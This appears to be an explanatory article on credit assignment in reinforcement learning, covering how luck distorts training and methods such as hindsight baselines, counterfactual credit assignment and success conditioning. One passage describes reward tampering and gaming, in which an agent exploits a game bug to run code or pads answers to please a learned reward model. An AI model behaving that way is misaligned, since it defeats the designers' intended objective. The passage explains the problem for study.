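# Rewarding causal contribution rather than correlated luck in agent training

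## Credit, luck and cause in agent training

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a computer program, called the agent. The agent takes a series of actions in an environment and receives a number that scores the result. A training algorithm then makes the actions that preceded a high score more likely and those that preceded a low score less likely. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much credit each action should get for the result. It is hard because results also depend on things outside the agent's control, such as other agents' actions, random draws, or which problem came up.

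Credit is the share of an outcome that a training method assigns to one action or one agent. Luck is the part of an outcome due to factors that the credited action did not influence. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) uses a football match to illustrate how an agent can get credit for luck. Alice joins a friendly game with children she has never met. She plays below her best and makes some mistakes, but her teammate Megan, a strong player, scores the winning goal. If a standard algorithm trained Alice with +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, every move she made during the game would become more likely, including her mistakes.

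Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the problem in 1961. A game of chess yields a single win or loss, but the player makes a vast number of decisions along the way. Minsky thought that giving each decision an equal share of the credit would work only where the decisions were largely independent, and that machines built that way would be weak problem solvers. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) still found little discussion of what credit is mathematically.

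Language models that act as agents have made the question more pressing. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per task. The usual feedback is a single judgement at the end. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, gives every token of an attempt the same credit. In a failed attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound actions after it.

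### How reward changes a policy

An episode is one run through a task. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $R_t$, which may be zero until the very end. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses actions. It is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The return is the total reward of the episode, often with later rewards discounted. Counted from step $t$ onwards, it is

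$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The aim of training is a policy with the highest possible expected return.

The basic policy-gradient method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, plays an episode and then changes the weights as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \,\bigl(G_t - V(s_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

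The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action the agent took more probable in that state. The bracket sets the size and sign of the change, so the action becomes more likely if the bracket is positive and less likely if it is negative. The step size $\alpha$ scales the whole change, and $\gamma^t$ gives less weight to later steps.

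The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives the rule from the fact that the derivative of a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$. This lets one rewrite the slope of the expected return as an average, over episodes, of the return times the direction above. One can estimate that average by playing episodes, without a model of the environment. That makes the method easy to apply almost anywhere, but it also means that the algorithm has no information about why a return was high.

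The formula does take time into account. The bracket contains $G_t$, the return from step $t$ onwards, which excludes earlier rewards. An action can affect only what comes after it, so Mesnard and colleagues call it pointless to credit an action with past rewards. A pass in the fortieth minute cannot have helped cause a goal in the tenth. Including earlier rewards would add noise to the update without changing its average. But time order is the formula's only causal test, so every later reward counts towards an action's credit, whether or not the action contributed to it. Mesnard and colleagues call this fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc*.

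The baseline $V(s_t)$ is a predicted return, here the average return from state $s_t$ under the current policy. The algorithm subtracts it from the actual return before updating the policy, so an action gains probability according to how far the result beat the prediction. This does not distort the average update as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. The baseline does little for Alice because she knows nothing about Megan before the match. She assumes an average teammate and puts the chance of winning at 50%, which makes her expected return 0. When they win, the bracket is +1 for each of her moves. If she had known how good Megan was, she might have put the chance at 95%. Her expected return would then have been 0.9, and the bracket for each move only +0.1.

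The bracket estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action is, in expected return, than the policy's average action in the same state. The advantage is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. It averages over everything that could happen next, and the bracket estimates it from the one outcome that occurred.

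*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) gives the example of two people who each pick their favourite lottery numbers, and one of them wins a million dollars. If one ticket in a million wins, every choice of numbers has an expected prize of one dollar, so no choice has any advantage over another, even though the winner receives 999,999 dollars more than expected. The paper treats chance as the moves of a second player, nature, which allows any return to be broken down exactly. The return equals the average return from the starting state, plus the advantages of the agent's actions (skill), plus the corresponding terms for nature's moves (luck). For the winning ticket, the sum is 1 + 0 + 999,999.

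### Interventions and counterfactuals

The advantage is defined for a kind of situation, but Alice may want to know whether her team would have won one particular match, with the same teammate and opponents, if she had played differently there. To make that question precise, researchers use a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and independent random noise.

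Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, showed that one can always write an agent and its environment so that the next state is a fixed function of the present state, the action and a noise term, and the action is a fixed function of what the agent has seen so far and another noise term. All the chance in the episode comes from the noise terms. In their example of a choice between two job offers, the noise stands for the working conditions and everything else about the two companies that the applicant cannot influence.

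Such a model can be used to answer two kinds of question. Interventional questions are about what would happen if we set a variable to a chosen value. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in the same episode, with the same noise, if an action had been different. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) illustrates the difference with a driver who takes Sepulveda Boulevard home, sits in traffic for an hour and regrets not taking the freeway. An experiment that randomly assigned drivers to the two roads would give the average time for each, but not the time this driver would have needed on the freeway that evening. The hour in traffic is evidence about conditions that evening, since a brush fire, for example, may have slowed traffic everywhere. The book adds that credit, blame and regret concern individual cases like this one, which interventions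 alone cannot capture.

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the noise from what happened, change the action, and recompute the outcome. Suppose Alice has the ball near the goal and can either shoot or pass to Megan. The goalkeeper is off balance with probability 0.2 and, independently, Megan is unmarked with probability 0.5. A shot scores only if the goalkeeper is off balance. A pass leads to a goal if the goalkeeper is off balance or Megan is unmarked, or both. A goal is worth 1.

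If an intervention forces Alice to shoot, she scores with probability 0.2. If it forces her to pass, the team scores unless the goalkeeper is steady and Megan is marked, so the probability of scoring is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is 0.4 higher than if she shoots.

Now suppose that Alice shot and scored.

1. Infer the noise. A shot goes in only when the goalkeeper is off balance, so the probability of that rises from 0.2 to 1. The goal carries no news about Megan, who remains unmarked with probability 0.5.
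2. Change the action. Replace whatever rule led Alice to shoot with the instruction to pass, and leave the rest of the model alone.
3. Recompute the outcome. With the goalkeeper off balance, the pass leads to a goal as well.

The return would have been 1 either way, so shooting instead of passing made a difference of 0 in this episode. But if Alice's policy chooses each option half the time, her baseline is 0.4, and the policy-gradient update weights the shot by 1 − 0.4 = +0.6. Training would reinforce shooting, the worse action, because the goalkeeper stumbled.

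If she had shot and missed, we would infer instead that the goalkeeper was steady. A pass would then have paid off with probability 0.5, so the shot would earn a credit of −0.5. One shot in five scores, so over many shots the average credit is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4, which equals the gap between the two interventions. More generally, Buesing and colleagues proved that counterfactual answers, averaged over the episodes one might observe, agree with the interventional answer. Counterfactual reasoning therefore doesn't alter which action is better on average, but it changes how credit is distributed across individual episodes, which matters to an algorithm that has to learn from a limited number of them.

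Leaving out the inference step turns the calculation back into an intervention, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) notes. This is an easy mistake to make when testing whether a search query helped a language-model agent, because the natural test is to go back, substitute another query and let the agent continue. The agent samples its later words at random, and Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Luck, Different Choice* that a new run makes new random draws. The difference between the two outcomes therefore includes both the effect of the query and the difference in luck at every later step.

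An action's measured contribution also depends on the reference action, the alternative, or inaction, against which it is compared. Alice's shot is worth −0.4 on average compared with a pass, but −0.2 compared with her usual half-and-half mixture of shooting and passing. The second figure is the shot's advantage. Zhang argues that a credit method should specify its reference, since different references define different quantities.

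The other choice is the causal model. Suppose that the shot and the pass had depended on separate luck, with the same success rates of 0.2 and 0.6. Experiments that force one action at a time could not distinguish this model from the original. But under this model, the chance that a pass would have scored is still 0.6 after a successful shot, so the shot earns +0.4 instead of 0. Mesnard and colleagues point out that several structural causal models can fit the same data, so a counterfactual typically requires knowledge of the model as well as of outcomes. Any claim that an action earned its reward in a given episode therefore depends on assumptions about the noise.

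### Cause, route and measure

Even a perfect counterfactual answers only one of three questions about a rewarded action. The questions are worth separating because a training method can succeed on one and fail badly on another.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a small decision problem in which the agent's last action sometimes has no effect on the reward. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin determines it regardless of the last action. An agent that wins the toss has a return of 1 against a baseline of 0.5, so the ordinary update gives its last action a credit of +0.5, when the correct credit is zero. Training makes the same error with the search agents that Surio and colleagues study when it rewards a wasted query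 because the episode happened to end well.

An agent's actions can cause a high score by a route that its designers don't accept. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a capable agent could use the bug to maximise its score directly. A counterfactual comparison would give those moves full credit, because the agent would have scored less by playing normally. As a measure of cause, that credit would be correct, since luck would play no part in the score.

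Reward tampering is inappropriately influencing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. Everitt and colleagues study it with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark an agent's decisions and objectives. They distinguish tampering, where an agent rewrites the scoring rule or corrupts the information that feeds it, from gaming, where an agent exploits a badly written rule.

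Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would reflect the designers' aim. The two can differ even when the agent doesn't tamper with its reward. Suppose a company trains a network to predict how highly people will rate an answer, and the well-researched answers in its training examples also happened to be the long ones. The network may then learn to give longer answers higher scores. The correlation between length and quality is spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but does not reflect what causes the intended result. An agent that pads its answers would cause its own high reward without giving the reader better answers.

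Accurate causal credit does not protect against the padding or the Mario bug, and it could make both worse. Luck makes it harder to tell which actions earned a reward, which slows the learning of bad habits as well as good ones. A method that removed this noise would need fewer episodes to single out the moves that run the code.

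## When luck misleads training and when it averages out

After one lucky goal, the policy gradient makes Alice more likely to shoot when she should pass, but over many matches it makes her less likely to. With a baseline of 0.4, the update weights a shot by +0.6 if it scores, which happens one time in five, and by −0.4 if it misses. The average weight is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = −0.2, which is the shot's advantage. The same calculation for a pass gives +0.2. Single updates are often wrong, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

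### Why luck cancels, and what it costs

Luck cancels for the same reason that a baseline does no harm. Write the return as $G = q(a) + L$, where $q(a)$ depends on the action and $L$ is luck that is independent of it. Luck then contributes the following to the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[L]\,\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[L]\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

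The last sum is always 1, so its slope is zero. A windfall makes whichever action came before it more likely. But over many episodes, windfalls follow each action in proportion to how often the policy picks it, so these updates cancel out. The cancellation requires fresh episodes from the current policy, because actions occur with the probabilities $\pi_\theta$ only in those episodes.

The price is extra episodes. Suppose two actions differ by 1 in expected reward, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. After $n$ trials of each action, the measured gap has a standard error of $10\sqrt{2/n}$. For the true gap of 1 to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, $n$ must be $2 \times 19.6^2$, or about 770. If the noise follows a bell curve, the worse action looks better surprisingly often before then:

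| Trials of each action | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the worse action looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 47% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 41% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 770 | 0.5 | 2.5% |

Even with 770 trials of each, the measured gap passes the threshold only about half the time. Passing it 80% of the time takes about 1,570 trials of each. The number of trials needed is proportional to the square of the ratio of noise to gap, so an action with half the effect needs four times as many. Mesnard and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as tasks become longer and involve more agents, because each action then affects an ever smaller part of the outcome.

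Mistakes in scoring can act like luck too. Developers often train language models using a program, called a verifier, that marks answers right or wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a verifier's errors in one number, J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5, and a correct answer earns 0.5 more reward on average than a wrong one. As long as J is positive, the errors mainly slow training down. At zero the reward no longer separates right from wrong, and below zero it favours wrong answers. But averaging doesn't remove the error when a verifier reliably accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, because the agent causes each false acceptance by giving that kind of answer.

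A reward drawn at random is pure luck, so its average update should be zero. Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that random rewards raised the score of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another explanation is clipping, a limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping would be a true exception to the cancellation argument, because it alters the updates so that random ones need not cancel. Researchers disagree about whether clipping's effect is large enough to matter.

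The cancellation argument holds only for a fixed policy, and training keeps changing the policy. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, action B always gives 0.7, and the agent starts by choosing each half the time. Without a baseline, whichever action the agent tries first becomes more likely, because both rewards are positive. A run of early Bs can leave the agent settled on B, with little chance of trying A again. With the average reward of 0.85 as the baseline, B counts as −0.15, so choosing it makes A more likely. The average update from the 50–50 starting point is the same with or without the baseline.

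*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls the first pattern committal behaviour. It found such differences even between baselines that produced equal variance. With the natural policy gradient, a variant of the algorithm, the baseline that minimizes variance can lead to a suboptimal policy, while some larger baselines guarantee that training reaches the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) showed that using the policy's average return as the baseline can also ensure this. Luck in the agent's early choices can therefore affect the final policy, even though each update is unbiased.

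### Copying lucky episodes

Some methods skip the policy gradient and train a policy to copy episodes that went well. Decision Transformer, a system from 2021, learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action from the current state and the return that followed. To use it, one enters a high return and takes the action it predicts. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, used a simple gamble to show how this can fail. The agent chooses once between two gambling machines and a safe option:

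| Action | Possible returns | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| First machine | +5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Second machine | +1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe option | always +1 | +1 |

Suppose the records contain 600 episodes, 200 of each action, and we ask for a return of 1. About 100 plays of the second machine paid 1, and so did all 200 safe plays. A policy that copies these 300 episodes plays the second machine a third of the time, and its average return is (1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17. Asking for 5 is worse, because only the first machine ever paid 5, so the policy always plays it and loses 5 on average.

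More data wouldn't help, because with 600 million episodes the second machine would still account for a third of those that returned 1. The model learns how often each action preceded a return of 1, but the agent needs to know what return to expect after each action. Paster and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, a policy trained this way reliably achieves the outcome it is asked for only if selecting on that outcome leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Here, selecting episodes that returned 1 removes every loss of 6, which raises the second machine's chance of paying from 0.5 to 1 in the selected episodes.

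A policy gradient that starts from the same even mixture of actions gets the right answer, because the losses stay in the data. The average return is −2.17, so the advantages are −2.83 for the first machine, −0.33 for the second and +3.17 for the safe option.

ESPER, the remedy proposed by Paster and colleagues, groups recorded episodes by how the agent behaved, while ensuring that the groups carry no information about how chance events turned out. It then replaces each episode's return with its group's average. In the gamble, the groups can be the three actions, so only safe plays have a group average of 1. In the paper's experiments, the best average return in the gamble was −0.02 for the return-conditioned system and 1.0 for ESPER. In Connect Four, where a win counted as 1, the return-conditioned system scored 0.80 and ESPER scored 0.99. The opponent sometimes failed to play in the rightmost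 column, and the return-conditioned agent sometimes wrongly counted on that mistake. Only ESPER improved with more training data. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) likewise separated what a policy controls from what it doesn't, and did much better than Decision Transformer in highly random environments.

### When copying success is safe

Copying success is still a standard part of language-model training. Developers sample many answers, keep the correct ones and train the model on them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out what this optimises when each episode either succeeds or fails. If $\pi_0$ is the old policy, Bayes' rule gives the policy that exactly copies its successes:

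$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of success after action $a$, and $V(s)$ is the old policy's average chance. An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as likely to be chosen.

Russo proved that this policy solves a constrained optimisation problem. Among all policies within a certain distance of the old one, it has the greatest expected advantage over the states that the old policy visits. The distance is the $\chi^2$ divergence, $\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,(\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_0(a \mid s) - 1)^2$, which heavily penalises a shift towards actions the old policy rarely took. The constraint adds this distance up over the states that successful episodes visit. The data set the limit, through a quantity Russo calls action-influence:

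$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi_0}\,[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2}$$

This variance measures how much the chance of success varies with the action. In every state, it equals both the distance the policy moves and the new policy's average advantage divided by $V(s)$. Because the variance is never negative, exact copying can't make the policy worse.

The same equality explains why copying successes sometimes achieves almost nothing. Suppose two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a policy picks each equally often. Copying its successes changes the probabilities of picking them to 49.5% and 50.5%. The success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. When luck decides nearly every outcome, successes contain almost the same mix of actions as failures, so copying them barely changes the policy. Developers can easily detect such a small update, because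 they can measure how far the policy moved without running new episodes.

Paster's gamble falls outside the guarantee because a return of exactly 1 is not the goal. Selecting episodes with that return treats a loss of 6 and a loss of 15 alike. To account for the size of the losses, one can rescale returns to run from 0 to 1 and label each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. The three actions then succeed 50%, 62.5% and 80% of the time. Copying the successes shifts the policy from choosing each action a third of the time to choosing them 26%, 32% and 42% of the time, and the expected return rises from −2.17 to −1.69. After ten rounds, each with fresh episodes, the policy would choose the safe option 91% of the time.

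A cruder definition of success can work faster. If every return of at least 1 counts as success, one round gives the safe option half the probability and raises the expected return to −1.375. Even the request for exactly 1 did better than the recorded average, but it fell well short of the best option. If only a return of 5 counts, the expected return drops to −5. Russo found the same pattern with 100 options. Ninety-nine gave volatile results averaging 0.5, and one reliably gave about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds favoured the reliable option, and very high ones favoured volatile options that occasionally produced a huge result.

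Russo proved that one small copying step on fresh episodes changes the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE, a policy gradient method. The bias in the gamble therefore comes from defining success in a way that rewards something other than a high expected return.

### Hidden factors in logged data

Recorded data can mislead even if nobody filters it by outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example in which an operator decides each period whether to keep or replace an engine. At low mileage, half the engines are fragile and have a 0.7 chance of wearing out if the operator keeps them, while the other half have a 0.3 chance. An operator who kept them all would see half wear out.

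The operator who produced the log considered fragility but didn't record it, keeping 75% of the fragile engines and 25% of the sturdy ones. Three quarters of the kept engines in the log are therefore fragile, and the kept engines as a group wear out at a rate of 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. An agent that learned from this log would overestimate the risk of keeping an engine. It would estimate a return of 4.74 for a policy of keeping low-mileage engines and replacing high-mileage ones, when the true return is 5.34.

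A larger log would make the estimate more precise but still wrong. If the log recorded fragility, one could estimate wear separately for each kind of engine and weight the two rates by their true shares, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. In Rawat's simulations, this adjustment reduced the error in the estimated return from 0.60 to 0.01. Without a record of fragility, it may be impossible to tell from the log whether an action helps or harms.

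Fresh episodes avoid the problem because the agent's choices depend only on what it observes and its own random draw. The agent is therefore no more likely to keep a fragile engine than a sturdy one, unless it can observe the difference.

### Picking winners from small tests

Developers also choose between finished models, prompts or training runs, and usually keep the one with the highest score. Suppose four versions of an agent would each solve half of all tasks, and a developer tests each on its own random set of 16. Each score has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, and the highest of the four scores averages about 63%, which overestimates that version's true success rate by about 13 points. With 256 tasks per version, the overestimate would be about 3 points.

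Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average overstatement when a developer picks the best of $K$ candidates on fresh tasks:

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across candidates, and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The overstatement in the example is 12.5 × 1.03, or about 13 points, because none of the differences are real.

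In their experiments, Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Each round, the system generated four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of selection tasks. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 other tasks. With 16 selection tasks, the final instruction's score on those tasks exceeded its true accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In runs where a newer model started from an already good instruction, using 16 selection tasks produced an apparent gain of 12.5 points on one kind of task, where true accuracy fell by 2.2 points, and 14.1 points on another, where true accuracy did not change.

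Luck sometimes affected which instructions survived as well as how good they looked. On a question-classification test, the smallest model's true gain was 13.7 points with 16 selection tasks and 24.2 with 256. On school mathematics problems, using more selection tasks made no clear difference. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't improve complete runs. Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 unused tasks took less computation and removed the average overstatement of the gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

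This bias shrinks as data accumulate, unlike those in the gamble and the engine log. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows mathematically that it builds up while the candidates are close and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead.

### What removing luck changes

When a policy gradient trains on fresh episodes, removing luck from credit mostly speeds up learning, and the agent normally ends up preferring the same action either way. In the two-action example, if a hindsight baseline, which uses information that arrives after the action, removed three quarters of the variance, the agent would need about 190 trials of each action instead of 770.

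In the other settings, removing luck changes what the agent learns. Replacing each return in the gamble with the average for its action produces a policy that never plays a losing machine, where the original policy played it a third of the time. Accounting for fragility can change the decision to keep an engine, and testing on more tasks can change which version of an agent a developer releases.

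## Using hindsight to estimate luck

Alice did not know how good Megan was before the match, but she does by the end. A training algorithm can use this later information to estimate how lucky an episode was. It predicts the return the agent's usual play would have brought in the actual circumstances, and subtracts this prediction from the actual return instead of subtracting the ordinary baseline. When the baseline accounts for Megan's strength, each of Alice's moves gets +0.1 for the win instead of +1.

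The same calculation works for Alice's choice between shooting and passing. As before, she picks each option half the time, and the goalkeeper is off balance one time in five, when either choice leads to a goal. Otherwise a shot fails and a pass works half the time. Suppose a recording later shows whether the goalkeeper was off balance. The hindsight baseline is then 1 for an off-balance goalkeeper and 0.25 for a steady one:

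| Goalkeeper | Alice's choice | Result | Credit with the ordinary baseline (0.4) | Credit with the hindsight baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off balance | Shot or pass | Goal | +0.6 | 0 |
| Steady | Shot | No goal | −0.4 | −0.25 |
| Steady | Pass | Goal | +0.6 | +0.75 |
| Steady | Pass | No goal | −0.4 | −0.25 |

A shot's average credit is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = −0.2, as before, so training still favours passing. But the variance of the credit falls from 0.24 to 0.15. If the recording also showed whether Megan was unmarked, the variance would fall to 0.10, and all of the remaining variance would come from Alice's own choice.

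Information that arrives after the choice can also ruin the calculation. If the recording showed only whether the ball went in, the baseline would equal the return, every credit would be zero, and Alice would learn nothing. A goal is partly a result of her choice. Goals follow passes three times as often as they follow shots, so a goal is also evidence about what she did.

### Counterfactual Credit Assignment

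Developers can sometimes choose suitable late information by hand. Mesnard and colleagues mention a StarCraft II system whose baseline used the opponent's private observations. This requires access to such information, and someone has to know that the agent's action could not have affected it. Their own method, Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA), learns what to extract from the episode. It has five steps:

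1. **Summarise the episode.** A network reads what happened, including everything after step $t$, and produces a set of numbers $\Phi_t$, the hindsight summary.
2. **Predict the return.** The hindsight baseline $V(s_t, \Phi_t)$ is a network that predicts the return from the state and the summary. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the squared error $(G_t - V(s_t, \Phi_t))^2$. Reducing it also trains the summary to contain whatever helps to predict the return.
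3. **Look for leaks.** A classifier $h(a \mid s_t, \Phi_t)$ estimates how likely each action was, given the state and the summary. Its loss is $-\log h(a_t \mid s_t, \Phi_t)$, which is small when it gives the actual action a high probability.
4. **Remove the leaks.** The independence loss measures how far the classifier's probabilities differ from the policy's: $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,[\log \pi(a \mid s_t) - \log h(a \mid s_t, \Phi_t)]$. It is zero when the summary carries no information about the action. It adjusts the summary and leaves the classifier alone, since otherwise training could reduce it by making the classifier worse.
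5. **Update the policy.** The fourth loss is the usual policy-gradient one, with $G_t - V(s_t, \Phi_t)$ as the credit.

The prediction and independence losses conflict. The action affects the return, so the summary that best predicts the return would reveal the action. A summary that does well on both losses has to predict the return from luck alone.

Mesnard and colleagues proved that if $\Phi_t$ is independent of the action given the state, the average update stays correct, for the same reason as with an ordinary baseline. They also proved that

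$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(G_t - V(s_t, \Phi_t))^2\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[(G_t - V(s_t))^2\bigr]$$

The theorem means that using the summary does not raise the variance of the credit. The best prediction of the return with the summary is at least as good as the best prediction without it, because the summary can be ignored. The theorem assumes an exact baseline and exact independence, and trained networks achieve neither. It also covers only the variance of the credit, not the variance of the whole update.

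A counterfactual normally requires a causal model, but CCA doesn't need one because it infers only the part of an episode's noise that the summary captures. Mesnard and colleagues showed that data alone then determine the counterfactual return, under the further assumption that independence in the data reflects the causal structure and not a numerical coincidence. This return is an average over all episodes with the same summary. When crediting an action, CCA also counts the agent's own later decisions as luck.

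### Leaks, apples and a door

Mesnard and colleagues first tested CCA on a one-step problem. The agent sees a number $C$ between −10 and 10 and chooses a number $A$ in the same range. Its reward is $-(C-A)^2$ plus random noise, so the best choice is always $A = C$. Afterwards it receives feedback that mixes $C$, $A$ and the noise.

If the baseline used this feedback directly, it could reconstruct the reward, and every action would get zero credit. The agent would treat the outcome as pure chance and all actions as equivalent, which the paper compares to learned helplessness. CCA has to extract the noise from the feedback without information about the action. It separated the two well enough that its performance hardly changed as the noise grew, while the ordinary policy gradient became much worse.

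At very low noise, however, CCA's performance fell. Its summary still leaked a little information about the action, so the baseline counted some of the action's effect on the reward as luck. Because the action determined almost all of the reward, there was little luck to remove, and the harm from the leak outweighed the benefit of the correction. Giving the independence loss less weight made the leak larger and performance much worse.

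The Key-to-Door tasks add a long delay. The agent can pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next, and open a door in the last room if it has the key. Picking up the key gives no reward, and opening the door gives a reward of 1. In the high-variance version, the apples in an episode are randomly worth either 1 each or 10 each, so an agent that collects them all gets 10 or 100. If both values are equally likely, the standard deviation of the apple reward is 45, compared with a benefit of 1 from the key. Detecting that benefit would take about 15,600 episodes with the key and as many without it, by the same calculation that gave 770 trials for a ratio of 10.

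An ordinary actor-critic (a policy gradient with a learned baseline) needed around 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. CCA learned the task quickly and consistently. In the low-variance version, where every apple is worth 1, both methods solved the task perfectly.

A third test mixed several tasks in one episode. The agent chose between coloured boxes in one room and received the reward for that choice after it had begun other tasks. CCA solved both the high-reward and the low-reward tasks in under 500 million steps, while the actor-critic had learned only the high-reward ones after 2 billion. These tests used small simulated worlds designed to make credit assignment hard, so the gains show how much hindsight can help when luck is the main obstacle.

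### Reasoning back from the outcome

An older method uses the very information that CCA removes. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, started from how likely it is that the agent had taken action $a$, given what happened later. If the outcome makes an action look more likely than the policy did, the action helped to bring the outcome about. Bayes' rule makes this precise for a later state $y$:

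$$\frac{h(a \mid s, y)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(y \mid s, a)}{P(y \mid s)}$$

Here $h$ is the hindsight probability of the action. The method, HCA, multiplies each later reward by this ratio minus 1. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to reaching $y$, so the action gets no credit for the reward there.

In Alice's case, a quarter of all goals follow shots, although she shoots half the time. The ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for a shot and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for a pass. A goal therefore gives shooting a credit of −0.5 and passing +0.5, whichever she did. Even a goal from a lucky shot makes her more likely to pass next time. Goals occur in 40% of episodes, so the average credits are −0.2 and +0.2, which are the true advantages. One of the method's attractions is that it can update actions the agent didn't take.

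Harutyunyan and colleagues also proposed a version that conditions on the total return $G$ and credits only the action taken:

$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, G)}\right) G$$

Its proof requires every action to have some chance of producing every return that can occur. Without that, the formula can change the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose action A always gives a return of 1, action B always gives 0.7, and the agent currently picks A 80% of the time. Each return can come from only one action, so $h = 1$ for the action taken. A's credit is then (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2 and B's is (1 − 0.2) × 0.7 = 0.56, so the average update makes the worse action more likely. Training would settle at choosing A about 59% of the time.

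The two versions also failed on different tasks in the 2019 experiments. In one task, an early choice determined the final reward, with random rewards in between. Conditioning on states worked best under this noise, while conditioning on the return did about as well as the ordinary policy gradient, because the return contained all the noise. In another task, two actions usually led to different states with similar, noisy rewards. Both versions beat the ordinary method when the agent could see which state it had reached, but only the return version did when it couldn't.

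Both depend on a good estimate of $h$. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) listed efficiently learning $h$ from limited data as an open problem. Mesnard and colleagues found that both versions of HCA struggled with the door and the apples in Key-to-Door, even at low variance, and thought errors in the learned probabilities might be the cause.

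The estimate is even harder for language-model agents, because each action is a piece of text and the number of possible actions is enormous. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduced HCAPO, which it describes as the first framework to bring HCA to such agents. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), HCAPO runs the language model again with the outcome included and uses the probability the model now gives to the action, instead of training a separate classifier.

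### Why states earn false credit

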